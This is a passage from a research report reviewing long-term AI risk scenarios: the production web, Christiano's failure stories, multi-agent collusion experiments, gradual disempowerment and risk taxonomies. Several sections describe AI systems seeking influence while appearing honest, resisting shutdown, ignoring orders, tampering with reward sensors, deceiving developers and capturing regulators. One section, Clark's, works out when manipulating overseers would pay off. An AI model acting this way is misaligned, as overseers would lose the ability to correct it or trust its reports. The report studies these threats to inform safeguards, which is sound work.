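The most automated companies negotiate and deliver faster than the rest, and they increasingly trade with each other. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities join manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, and together they can operate without buying from anyone outside the group. One company produces a software engineering assistant that also upgrades the management assistant. Within a few years, most of these companies replace all their workers with software and robots and give the workers generous redundancy packages.

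For a while, people do very well, because the companies sell them many goods at very low prices. Banks run by humans are too slow for the companies, so the companies switch to digital currencies, which leaves auditors with little to examine. Legal action against the companies is hard because antitrust cases depend mainly on whether consumers are worse off. Even the companies' own board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or just keeping them content.

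Eventually, everyone realises that the companies are working towards something incompatible with human survival. By then, people depend on the companies for basic needs, and the companies' facilities are too widespread and well defended to shut down. The companies no longer need to please anyone, and less and less of what they do benefits people. They gradually use up or destroy resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

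No company in the story aims to kill anyone, but their goals still matter. Critch says each company's objective could be loosely described as maximising production in its industry, but it is really a large, opaque network of parameters that developers tuned for productive business practices during the early boom. The companies are therefore misaligned as well as competitive, so the story doesn't show that competition would be enough to cause extinction if their systems cared about people.

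The story is also more convincing about how companies would automate than about why nobody would stop them. In one version of Critch's story, governments demand detailed reports from the companies. Some countries then relax their rules to attract business, their economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or lose influence. When people later ask for a shutdown, governments find that this would mean civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. The countries are in the same position as the firms in the two-firm game, and the argument has the same weakness, because countries might agree on common rules while the companies were still small.

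### Robust agent-agnostic processes

Critch tells several versions of the story. In one, companies automate engineering before management. In another, banks automate themselves to avoid losing their customers. In the fastest, software organisations that trade in a new digital currency take over much of the economy within about two years. People die out in every version because the pressure to produce more cheaply and quickly remains, whoever responds to it first.

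He calls such a pattern a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it tends to continue after someone disrupts it, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't much matter who carries out each step. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The group still arrives even if different people lead at different times.

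The comparison also suggests how to intervene. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade one person to leave the group. Similarly, Critch thinks that aligning or shutting down one AI system or company may be harder, and achieve less, than changing the conditions under which all of them compete.

Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who contributed to the idea and commented on it as tkgilbert, argued that relationships between roles, such as producer and consumer, explain the important decisions better than the character of any particular firm. An investigator would ask whether the market has monopolies, how regulation works, whether companies are likely to capture the regulator, and whether there are unions. Gilbert thought the most likely route to disaster was a market failure that might call for new grounds for antitrust action against AI firms.

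Critch accepts that one could describe the production web by what each company did as well as by the overall process. He compares the two descriptions to chemistry and biology, which are both true of the human body. Someone who looks at the companies would try to give each one a strong preference against harming people, while someone who looks at the process would try to make competition less intense. He thinks both approaches are valuable and arguably necessary, but admits that nobody has worked out how much competition would be tolerable in any given industry.

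Critch applies the idea to war as well. Two countries use AI to watch each other's weapons, and each threatens annihilation if it detects an attack. Then a system malfunctions and reports an attack that isn't happening. In one version the system retaliates automatically, in another it misinforms human officers whose orders are to retaliate, and everyone dies in both. Human involvement makes no difference here because the danger lies in the policy of answering a perceived attack with annihilation. More reliable sensors would help too, and Critch doesn't object to also calling the war an accident.

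One reader who admired the post doubted its assumption that a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to automation. How quickly automated firms take over also depends heavily on how much faster they grow. Suppose that fully automated firms make up 1 per cent of an industry and grow by 20 per cent a year, while the others grow by 5 per cent. The automated firms will make up half the industry after about 34 years, even if no existing firm changes how it works. If they grow by only 10 per cent a year, it will take about 99 years. A process that is robust in Critch's sense can therefore still leave people decades to change its course, although imitation would shorten that time and public resistance would lengthen it.

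Another reader called the post a distraction because he thought the biggest problems come from the goals of AI agents. Christiano also disagreed with Critch about this, although competition plays a large part in his own best-known account of catastrophe.

### Christiano's two scenarios

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) expects companies, governments and armies to use AI widely before anything goes badly wrong, and he rejects the picture of one malicious system suddenly overpowering everyone. He describes two ways things might go wrong.

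Trial and error works best on goals that people can measure quickly. If someone wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, they can try many messages and see which ones work. They can't use this method to help Bob decide whether voting for Alice would lead to the kind of society he wants. Machine learning can test far more strategies than people can, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between what is easy to measure and what matters.

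He gives examples of where this could lead. Police forces that try to reduce complaints and make people feel safer end up hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. Companies that pursue profit come to rely on manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors try to use their wealth to change the world, but their advisers only persuade them that they are succeeding.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that people can avoid the damage from a bad proxy if they keep correcting it in time, and Christiano expects that to work for a while. But as the systems become more complex, people will need AI to make the corrections, and that AI will also pursue something easy to measure. Eventually, he writes, "millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals" will collectively work against large attempts to fix the problem. People may be getting richer meanwhile, so even well-informed observers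 will disagree about whether anything is wrong. He also expects any country that slows down to fall behind economically and militarily.

In Christiano's other scenario, some systems seek influence for themselves. Training tries a huge number of behaviors and keeps those that score well. A system that wants influence has reason to score well, because people give more work and authority to systems that perform well. Its score would therefore look like that of a system that simply wanted to do its job.

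Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. Many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, whereas the goal its designers intended is a narrower target. But training changes a system gradually, so it might learn roughly the right goal before it is sophisticated enough to get good scores by seeking influence. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default, and possible but less likely that it would appear almost every time despite a serious effort to prevent it.

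If influence-seeking behavior did appear, it would be hard to remove, because giving more responsibility to systems that seem honest would reward those that are best at seeming honest. At first, influence-seeking systems would mostly make themselves useful, and people would deal with those that failed conspicuously. The danger comes when society depends on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. Influence-seeking systems would then have less to gain from behaving well. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack might start a series of failures that leaves them in control. This might also happen quietly. For example, a general might give an order and find that the automated forces ignore it.

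AI systems are agents in both of Christiano's scenarios. In the measurement scenario, they pursue proxies for what people want and together resist correction, though none of them needs to seek power. In the influence scenario, they do seek power, and some would defend themselves against being shut down. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* still counts the measurement scenario as a risk with structural causes, because competent people without bad intentions hand over control to stay competitive. That is a fair description of why people adopt the systems, but Christiano's explanation of why people can't take control back also requires the systems to be pursuing goals.

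### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Critch and Christiano describe hypothetical future scenarios, while *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) collects smaller examples, many from experiments or real markets. It sorts the failures by whether the AI systems have the same goals and whether people want them to cooperate.

Miscoordination happens when systems share a goal but act in incompatible ways. Hammond and colleagues tested this with language models that chose how a car should respond to an emergency vehicle. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right, as drivers do in America, and another to pull over to the left, as drivers do in India. When the two were combined, the cars failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Each rule was good on its own, and the failure came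 from combining them. The experimenters chose incompatible rules on purpose, so the result doesn't measure how often such clashes would occur on real roads.

Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" more broadly than usual, to mean any case where systems with partly different goals could have reached an outcome that was better for at least one of them and worse for none. Two firms that both drop human review are in conflict in this sense, since both would have been better off if both had kept it.

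Their experimental example comes from GovSim, a 2024 test by Piatti and colleagues in which groups of language models had to share a lake full of fish, a common pasture, or an environment that could absorb only so much pollution. Taking more benefited each model at first, but if they all took too much, the resource collapsed. Of 15 models, even the best kept the resource going in only 54 per cent of cases. None of the models was trying to empty the lake. These systems are old, and newer ones may do much better, so the experiment is stronger evidence that such a collapse can happen than of how likely it is today.

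In collusion, the systems cooperate when people want them to compete. In 2017, many German petrol stations began to use algorithms that adjusted prices according to past sales, competitors and the weather. A study by Assad and colleagues found that adoption raised profit margins by 28 per cent in markets with two stations, and by 9 per cent across markets with more than one. Hammond and colleagues think this strongly suggests that the algorithms had learned to keep prices high. An algorithm can learn to collude without being told to if it learns by trial and error that undercutting a rival is unprofitable. However, higher margins are indirect evidence, because they don't show how the algorithms arrived at their prices.

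Progress in AI may affect these failures differently. Hammond and colleagues expect better communication and reasoning to solve many miscoordination problems. Conflict and collusion could get worse, because a more capable system may be better at pursuing its owner's interest at everyone else's expense. A remedy for one failure can also worsen another. The ability to make reliable agreements might let two banks' systems keep human review in place, but it could also let two petrol stations' systems fix prices.

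The harms in these examples, higher petrol prices for drivers in Germany and the death of the simulated fish, are far from a catastrophe. The examples support the claim that AI systems can together produce results that none of their owners wanted, or that harm people outside the group. An argument that such results could lead to extinction still needs a further step, such as the dependence on automated industry that Critch describes or the failure of correction that Christiano describes.

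### When nothing pushes back

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, helps to explain why some interactions settle down and others run out of control. It examines feedback, in which the behaviour of the parts changes the whole system and the system then changes the parts. The system can reach a balance if some feedback reinforces a change and some restrains it, but it becomes unstable if all of the feedback reinforces the change.

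They illustrate this with language models that learn from text on the web. The models' false statements end up on the web, where later models may learn from them. The quality of the web need not decline as long as people correct the errors. But if developers collect the text without checking it, each generation of models may add to the errors of the last. Hammond and colleagues mention a simpler case from 2011, in which two pricing programs on Amazon kept adjusting their prices in response to each other until a biology textbook was listed at $24 million.

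Nobody had to buy the book, so the mistake was harmless. In the production web, most of the usual restraints on the companies have stopped working. Customers are happy with the prices, courts see no injury to consumers, and countries that regulate strictly lose business. Darius and colleagues worked from existing literature and imagined scenarios about electricity grids and welfare services, which can show how such a breakdown might happen but not how likely it is.

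*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, is mainly about who could restore the missing restraint. It divides the uses of AI agents into three tiers. In the simplest, one organisation runs all the agents and can change or stop any of them. In the next, several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, as sellers do in an online marketplace, and none of them controls the whole. In the most open tier, agents meet on the public internet with no central authority. As agents move into more open settings, each organisation can prevent fewer of the possible failures by itself.

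Reid and colleagues warn that a system made up of individually safe agents is not necessarily safe. A company can test each agent and still miss a failure that builds up over many interactions, so they recommend running the whole system in a controlled environment. They also point out that many agents may be copies of one design, so a single flaw can appear in all of them at once, whereas human employees would be less likely to make the same mistake at the same time.

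They concluded from conversations with selected companies in mid-2026 that few organisations were deliberately building systems of connected agents. Coding tools that hand parts of a job to several worker agents were an exception. But automated systems from different firms already affected each other in markets without being deliberately connected. Large retailers, for example, used software that changed prices many times a day in response to competitors.

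The report sets market failures aside and focuses on interactions between agents. It therefore leaves out the pressure that leads both firms in the earlier game to drop human review. Each firm's AI could pass every test and the managers could still decide to stop checking it, so a regulator would need to examine the firms' incentives as well as their software to detect the problem. Testing a whole system before use is also much easier for one company's agents than for an industry, where firms have different owners and new ones keep joining.

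## Can people lose control gradually while AI systems do what they are told?

Regulators can change the incentives that lead firms to drop human review, but only if their government still has reasons to look after its citizens. Governments have such reasons partly because they need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. Companies also need people as workers and customers. Some researchers think advanced AI could remove these needs, and that people could then lose control of their institutions even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

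In January 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues named this possibility gradual disempowerment. Their argument consists of six claims:

1. Large social systems, such as the economy and the state, currently serve human preferences fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems in line through deliberate choices, such as voting and buying, and also because the systems depend on human work and thought.
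3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so drift in one can worsen drift in the rest.
6. If they drift far enough together, people could become unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive. That would be an existential catastrophe.

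All of this can happen while AI systems do what they are told. A betting company, for example, already makes money from customers who can't stop gambling, though its staff may be reluctant to target them. An AI system that followed the company's instructions would find those customers more reliably, and it wouldn't hold back from targeting them unless someone had designed it to.

People have explicit influence through votes and purchases, and implicit influence because institutions depend on their work. Suppose a government orders its police to break up a peaceful protest. Voters can remove the government at the next election, but officers can also refuse the order or carry it out half-heartedly, and civil servants can resign. This second check exists because the government can't act without people, and we easily overlook it because no society has ever been without it. Explicit influence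 also partly depends on people's work. An election result matters because officials act on it, and a boycott matters because the boycotters have money, which most of them earn by working.

### What automation would remove from the economy

In the United States, household consumption makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and about 60 per cent of income goes to workers. The first figure is a share of spending and the second a share of income, so they shouldn't be added. Companies make so many things that people want partly because households do most of the spending, using money they get mostly from work.

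Suppose total output is 100. Workers earn 60 and spend all of it, while owners of capital receive 40 and spend a quarter of it on themselves. Household consumption is then 70, in line with the US figures. Now suppose automation cuts wages to a tenth of output, while owners still spend a quarter of their income.

| | Before | After automation, same output | After automation, output triples |
|---|---|---|---|
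| Total output | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Wages | 60 | 10 | 30 |
| Household consumption | 70 | 32.5 | 97.5 |
| Consumption as a share of output | 70% | 32.5% | 32.5% |

The example leaves out taxes and treats workers and owners as separate groups, although many people are both. It still shows how a boom could hide the problem. If output triples, people consume more than before, but their spending directs only about a third of the economy. Owners and their companies decide where the rest goes, which may be into more data centres.

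Kulveit and colleagues call a loss of this kind relative disempowerment, because people have a smaller share of influence even if they are richer. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer reliably get what they need to live. The table also shows that both can happen at once. Someone who lives only on wages has half their former income even when output triples, and could be in serious trouble while the average person is doing well.

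Relative disempowerment could also become absolute. Farms and data centres both need land, water and electricity. If automated companies control most of the spending, they can outbid households for them without any intent to harm people. A company that held back would risk losing business to one that didn't, as in the production web.

### The state and culture

States have historically needed their citizens for revenue, administration and defence, and rulers have often granted rights in return. If automated companies paid most of the taxes and software did most of the administrative and military work, a government could ignore its people and still function. Rentier states, whose governments get most of their revenue from oil or other natural resources and so depend less on taxpayers, are a partial precedent. But Norway has a great deal of oil and is still a democracy, which suggests that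 democratic institutions can last if they are built before the oil money arrives.

Unlike the coup discussed earlier, gradual disempowerment can happen without plotters who want power. Elections could continue on schedule while officials approve recommendations that they no longer have the staff or knowledge to question.

*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) treats beliefs, stories and customs as cultural variants that compete to spread. A custom that ruined the communities practising it tended to disappear with them, which gave people weak protection against harmful customs. But AI systems can produce and spread ideas without living by them. According to Sahoo, they can displace people as makers of culture, as curators of what reaches an audience, and as companions with whom others work out what they believe.

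His example is "Sydney", a volatile and manipulative persona that emerged from Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users drew it out and wrote about it, and their articles and posts likely became training material for later models. Researchers found that they could prompt models from other companies into similar behaviour. The case shows how a pattern might pass between AI systems through the web, although people did much of the spreading. It doesn't show that people's values changed.

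### Why one safeguard may not protect the others

People could try to use the parts of society they still control to repair the parts they are losing. For instance, a government could require companies to employ people, and the public could punish companies that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people would coordinate in time, mainly because automated companies can spend more on lobbying and on persuading the public as they grow richer. Economic pressure would then also affect the government and public opinion that were supposed to resist it.

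Imagine a country that reserves half of all office jobs for people. The most automated companies pay a growing share of its taxes and tell ministers they will move abroad if the rule stays. Their services are cheap and popular, so many voters side with them. Repealing the rule then makes the companies richer and leaves voters with less to bargain with next time.

Critics reply that companies already ignore laws and wealth already buys influence, so AI may add little. Among those who take gradual disempowerment seriously, some see it as the continuation of a long trend, while others think the situation changes fundamentally once people are no longer needed. The second view is a stronger claim, and history is a poor test of it because even very unequal societies have needed workers.

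### Collapse after a long weakening

Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis also describes a gradual process, but in it institutions break down, whereas in Kulveit and colleagues' model they may run smoothly without people. She developed the hypothesis in opposition to the decisive hypothesis, and quotes Ord's view that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history".

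Kasirzadeh compares the decisive and accumulative cases by following how a disturbance spreads. In the decisive case, one superintelligent system reaches nearly every part of society, and each gain makes it harder to stop. In the accumulative case, many AI systems each damage the parts of society they touch. Damage in one part worsens damage in another, and society gradually loses its ability to correct itself. She likens this to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together change the climate.

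Kasirzadeh's main illustration is a thought experiment called the "perfect storm MISTER", set in 2040. The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, convincing fakes have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals use networks of hacked household devices to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to design pathogens. Surveillance has spread through democracies as well as dictatorships, so people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent hold more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Kasirzadeh does not present these numbers as forecasts.

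Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down already unstable financial markets, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people unwilling to trust official instructions, and faults in the AI systems that run healthcare and communications make everything worse. Governments are too busy at home to organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

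It is hard to tell from this story how much society's long weakening matters. Kasirzadeh says a modest shock could be enough once society is fragile, but the shock in the story is a simultaneous attack on the grids of three continents, which would be a disaster even for a healthy society. A clearer test would start with a shock that today's institutions could absorb and show how the institutions of 2040 fail to absorb it. The attack also seems deliberate, so part of the danger comes from whoever launched it.

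Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is far more closely connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread fast, but weaker evidence that a collapse would be permanent, since most economies were growing again within a couple of years.

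In MISTER, a blackout starts the final collapse. If automated institutions had stopped needing people, the same blackout might instead give people back some influence, provided they could still feed themselves, because the institutions would need them to do the work again. The warning signs also differ. Kasirzadeh wants a network of bodies that watch particular sectors and share data, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. If these bodies looked only for outages and market crashes, they could miss gradual disempowerment, because output might be rising and services improving. They would also need to track what people still do and decide. Sahoo proposes something like this for culture, an index of how much of what people watch and read is still made and chosen by people.

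### Would people put up with it?

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks both models treat society as too passive. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group include feedback that makes the risk worse but leave out feedback that restrains it, in which people see what is happening, organise and change its course.

People respond to what they believe about a technology as well as to its actual effects. If enough customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. A prediction about AI could instead make itself false, by frightening people into preventing what it predicts. Jedlička calls the most extreme version of this a social singularity, the point at which responses to the expected arrival of transformative AI become strong enough to redirect its development. That point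 could come before any technical breakthrough.

Jedlička's historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, who attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, the Writers Guild of America went on strike and demanded rules on the use of AI. He notes that many of the workers now affected are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. He can imagine politics splitting between "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and a resistance movement of people who have lost work or autonomy to it.

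He also doubts that people everywhere would lose control in the same way. The European Union has strong traditions of worker protection and market regulation, the Chinese state tightly controls companies, and the United States relies more on voluntary measures. These differences might let some societies keep safeguards that others give up. They could also weaken everyone's safeguards if countries that automate faster gain enough economic or military strength to pressure the rest.

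Jedlička's main criticism about feedback holds, though it is slightly too strong. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative path has a zigzag line to allow for partial recoveries, and her MISTER scenario includes protests, riots and wars. But in that scenario the unrest speeds up the collapse and never leads to better control of AI.

According to Jedlička, Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-enhanced security forces to contain a revolt. Timing is therefore very important, because a government that has already automated its police and army no longer has to worry about whether they will obey.

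Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Workers later won better conditions through unions and the vote, but their strikes worked because employers needed their labor. Gradual disempowerment would remove that pressure. The historical examples are therefore better evidence that people would resist than that they would succeed.

Sahoo suggests that resistance might never begin. People who lose their jobs know it, but culture shapes what people want, so people whose values had drifted might not feel they had lost anything. This is possible but hard to test, because contented people would look much the same whether their values had drifted or their lives had improved. The strikes and protests that Jedlička describes show that at least some people now object to AI's role in culture.

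People who did notice might lack the means to act. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes public bodies that move from one visible crisis to the next. Analysts who should be studying long-term risks are sent to deal with emergencies, and the best of them leave. Handing more decisions to AI then looks sensible, but doing so gives the remaining staff even less practice. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with some common safeguards. The simulation uses no data on how fast real institutions lose expertise, so these figures shouldn't be read as a forecast. Sahoo would deliberately give up some efficiency by protecting the budgets of bodies that work on prevention and reserving some important decisions for people, so that they stay in practice.

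Jedlička doesn't offer a complete predictive model, and he accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupted them. A failed revolt might entrench the existing order for decades. His criticism gives good reason to doubt that people would lose power smoothly, but it doesn't establish how likely they are to avoid that outcome.

### Why wouldn't the AI systems warn us?

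If AI systems do what people want, they might help people keep control. A well-aligned assistant could tell a minister that a new policy would make voters irrelevant in twenty years, and suggest a better one. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that aligned AI could even increase people's effective control of events. Human decision-makers can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and refusing to hand decisions to something better could be a serious mistake.

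The post also argues that a gradual problem is easier to deal with than a sudden one. By the time an AI takeover or an AI-enabled coup becomes obvious, it may be too late to stop it. Gradual disempowerment would give people time to see how it works, and they could use powerful AI to respond.

Kulveit replies to such arguments that organisations, not individuals, develop and deploy most AI. Organisations try to preserve themselves, and their aims match human interests less closely than they appear to. AI systems that faithfully serve companies and ministries may therefore strengthen those institutions at the expense of the people the institutions are meant to serve. Critics agree that aligning every AI to some institution's mission statement would be dangerous, but they expect individuals to have capable AI advisers of their own, which could warn them of this risk.

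Such advisers would make it less likely that people lose control without noticing, but they would help less with acting on the warning. In the earlier example of the two banks, each manager could understand the situation perfectly and still lose money by keeping human review when the other bank dropped it. Leaders also ignore good advice when it is unwelcome, and a company may not build a system that urges it to stop its most profitable work. AI advisers could help people negotiate binding agreements, but somebody would still have to enforce them.

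The timing of the help therefore matters a lot. Gradual change gives people more time to learn, but also to become dependent. If people act on their advisers' warnings while employers and governments still need them, they have bargaining power. Twenty years later, they might get better advice but have much less of that power.

### Would owning the machines be enough?

People who no longer earn wages could live on income from capital. Households could own shares in automated companies, perhaps through index funds, which hold a small part of every large listed company. Or governments could tax the companies and pay everyone an income.

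In the earlier example, workers earn 30 and owners receive 270 after output triples. A one-third tax on the owners' income would raise 90. If the government paid all of it to the workers, they would have 120, twice what they earned before automation.

Politics is the harder part, because shares and rights to a state income are worth something only as long as a government enforces them, and citizens would need that enforcement from a government that no longer relied on them. In the MISTER scenario, plans for a universal basic income fall short because of political constraints and corporate resistance to the necessary taxes. Index funds also have practical limits, since many people own no shares and much of the growth in a very fast-changing economy could happen in private companies that the funds don't hold.

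One objection is that pensioners in rich democracies do little paid work and still keep their incomes and votes, so institutions evidently don't serve only the people whose work they need. But workers have their own reasons to support pensions, since they expect to grow old and their parents may be drawing pensions already. We therefore can't infer from pensioners' position what would happen if nobody's work were needed.

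### A benevolent AI and the power to say no

In the model of Kulveit and colleagues, people can lose control even if no AI system seeks it. Clark argues that a similar outcome could arise from a single system with a well-chosen goal, because even an AI whose goal really is human welfare could have a reason to reduce people's power to override it.

A goal of promoting human welfare rules out killing everyone, because there would be no welfare left to promote. Not every goal that sounds kind rules this out, since a system told to minimise human suffering could succeed in a world with no people. But even a system that correctly aims at welfare could keep everyone healthy and comfortable while making sure that nobody ever used the off switch. Its goal permits this unless the goal also gives weight to people's informed control.

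Clark compares what such a system would gain by influencing its overseers with what it would risk. Suppose complete success at its goal is worth 100. There is a 10 per cent chance that the overseers will intervene, at a cost of 20, so the system expects to lose 2. It could try to influence them so that they intervene less often. The attempt costs 0.1 and has a 60 per cent chance of working, in which case the system recovers 1.5 of the expected loss. With probability p, the overseers discover the attempt and react harshly. That costs 30 in place of the 2 it expected to lose anyway, a difference of 28. The net gain is

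0.6 × 1.5 − 0.1 − 28p = 0.8 − 28p

The attempt is worthwhile if the chance of provoking a harsh reaction is below about 2.9 per cent. Good detection could therefore deter the system, whatever its goal.

The welfare goal itself provides a further deterrent, since manipulation harms the people manipulated, but Clark's main point is that this deterrent is tiny when a few people hold the override on behalf of many. If 1,000 overseers act for 8 billion people, even destroying all of the overseers' welfare would lower the total by only 0.0000125 on the scale of 100. The harm to the overseers could outweigh the gain only if their share of the population were at least as large as the share of the goal that manipulation recovers. A system that could recover 1 per cent of its goal would therefore be deterred only if it had at least 80 million overseers.

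The calculation weighs everyone's welfare equally and assumes that only the overseers are harmed. Clark also stipulates, by his own account without evidence, that the best the system could achieve equals the population's total welfare. If living under a power that nobody can check is bad for everyone, the harm falls on all 8 billion people and no longer looks negligible. In the example, a successful manipulation that left everyone 2 per cent worse off would do more harm than good. A goal that never allowed people's autonomy to be violated would also rule out manipulation. Clark accepts that his conclusion fails in both cases, but he thinks designers tend to write down the parts of welfare they can measure and can easily leave out people's power to say no.

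Like his case for self-preservation, this argument applies only to systems that place no value on being corrected, unlike the uncertain robot in the off-switch game. Clark says that people disagree about how often real systems would treat their goals as settled, and that nobody has tested whether they would be as sure of their own competence.

The system's incentive to manipulate people also shrinks as they intervene less often. If the chance of an intervention fell to 1 per cent, the system would expect to lose only 0.2, and a 60 per cent chance of recovering all of that would be worth 0.12, barely more than what it would give up by trying.

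Overseers may stop intervening because a system has earned their trust. To distinguish this from what he calls capture, Clark asks whether the overseers still have an accurate view of the system's conduct and could still act on what they saw. A hospital regulator who reads honest records and finds nothing wrong is trusting the system. If the system chooses which records the regulator sees, it has captured the regulator, even if every patient is doing well. The distinction is harder to apply when a system's work is too complex for anyone to judge, because the regulator can't have informed trust even in an honest system. A loss of human expertise like the one Sahoo describes could put regulators in this position without any manipulation.

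## How do the main taxonomies sort these risks?

Researchers' taxonomies sort long-term AI risks by what causes the harm, who is accountable for it, or how it unfolds. These distinctions matter because different risks can need different remedies. For example, stopping an AI system from manipulating its regulator would not help a regulator whose staff had lost the expertise to judge the system's work.

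Critch and Russell think a taxonomy of AI risks is useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful ways to intervene. They point out that sorting risks by whether the harm occurs on a prime-numbered day of the month would cover every case without doing either.

### Technical causes and paths to catastrophe

DeepMind's *Clarifying AI X-risk* (2022) grew out of the literature review described earlier and classifies threat models by technical cause and path to catastrophe. The cause is either specification gaming (training rewards the wrong thing) or goal misgeneralisation (the system learns the wrong goal from correct rewards). The path is either power-seeking by a misaligned system or the interaction of multiple systems. DeepMind expects every realistic scenario to involve many AI systems, so the number of systems doesn't determine the path. A threat model belongs under interaction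 if the harm comes from complex interactions between systems that people depend on heavily and can't easily stop.

The grid includes three threat models that this report has not yet discussed. Michael Cohen and colleagues argue that an advanced agent would tamper with the source of its reward. Nate Soares expects a system's abilities to carry over to new situations better than its alignment does. Evan Hubinger argues that training may favour systems that only pretend to share their designers' goals.

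| | Specification gaming | Both causes | Goal misgeneralisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned power-seeking | Cohen and colleagues | Carlsmith, Christiano (influence scenario), Cotra, Ngo, Shah | Soares, Hubinger |
| Interaction of multiple systems | Critch, Christiano (measurement scenario) | ? | ? |

Five accounts share one cell of the grid, and DeepMind concluded from this that alignment researchers may agree more than their disputes suggest. The shared cell is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because all five accounts would still hold if one of the two causes were absent, so they need not agree about why training goes wrong. DeepMind also concentrated on popular writings in which the main source of risk is technical, and left out those in which it is poor human decisions about how to use AI. A review that began with competition between companies or careless governments might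 have filled a different part of the grid or needed different categories.

The question marks show where DeepMind found no threat model, but such a catastrophe isn't necessarily unlikely. DeepMind said it hadn't analysed the interaction of multiple systems very much, and a candidate is easy to sketch. Suppose developers train delivery systems to fill orders quickly, and reward them correctly, when all orders come from people. The systems learn to fill any order. Years later, most orders come from automated companies, and the systems fill those just as quickly while households wait. Each system still pursues the goal it learned in training, which no longer fits the situation, and the damage comes from all of them together.

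DeepMind distinguishes the two technical causes by whether the feedback on the actual training data was good. Feedback is good if it rewards exactly the outputs that a competent, well-motivated AI would choose. DeepMind admits the odd consequence that a single wrong reward among a huge number makes a failure count as specification gaming, even if that reward had no effect on what the system learned.

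Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that is rewarded for keeping a room at a certain temperature, as measured by a sensor. At first, the agent can't tell whether its reward depends on the room's temperature or on the sensor's reading. In their account, a sufficiently advanced agent would run experiments to find out, and would then interfere with the sensor. DeepMind calls this specification gaming, while *Cheat sheet of AI X-risk*, a guide to threat models that grew out of an internship at EffiSciences, treats it as closer to goal misgeneralisation. Either could be right, depending on when the tampering began. If the agent tampered with the sensor while it was still learning, it received rewards it shouldn't have, which fits specification gaming. If the sensor was accurate throughout training, every reward was correct but the agent learned the wrong goal, which fits goal misgeneralisation.

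DeepMind's researchers also asked which threat model would be the most likely explanation if misaligned AI had caused a catastrophe. Because they assumed a catastrophe, their answer is no guide to how likely one is. In the scenario they chose, developers fine-tune large deep-learning models using human feedback, with few further fundamental innovations. Both technical causes contribute, though goal misgeneralisation contributes slightly more. The resulting system compares plans by their outcomes, judges those outcomes by a standard nobody intended, and seeks power. It hides this from its developers, who find its inner workings hard to interpret, and important people fail to understand the warning signs. In a later comment, one contributor still endorsed the scheme but was unsure whether language models would become goal-directed enough to deceive people in this way.

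The grid has no category for the failure of important people to understand, which is a human failure. According to the *Cheat sheet*, most threat models assume that society fails to regulate AI, take its time or agree not to deploy unsafe systems, and the social cause they mention most often is competitive pressure. The grid can miss such causes. For example, DeepMind classifies Critch's production web as specification gaming, although Critch said in discussion that the central problem was a failure to cooperate on alignment.

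The *Cheat sheet* sorts accounts of AI risk into three other classes. In some, society's failures decide the outcome. In others, intelligence has a hidden danger that emerges whatever the circumstances. The rest extrapolate from how companies build AI now. This grouping allows for political causes, but the *Cheat sheet* warns that it may be the least accurate part of the guide.

### Accountability

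Critch and Russell sort risks by who is accountable. They borrow from fault tree analysis, in which engineers start with the failure they want to avoid and keep dividing the ways it could happen, so that none is left out. Their tree starts with any harm from AI on the scale of a whole society and divides these harms using questions about the people who created the technology.

| Question | If the answer is no |
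|---|---|
| Is one unified group primarily accountable for creating the technology? | Type 1: diffusion of responsibility |
| Do its creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | Type 2: "bigger than expected", such as a lab leak or a surprisingly addictive product |
| Do they expect it to pose a substantial risk to society? | Type 3: "worse than expected", such as a popular product that creates problems and partly solves them only for its users |
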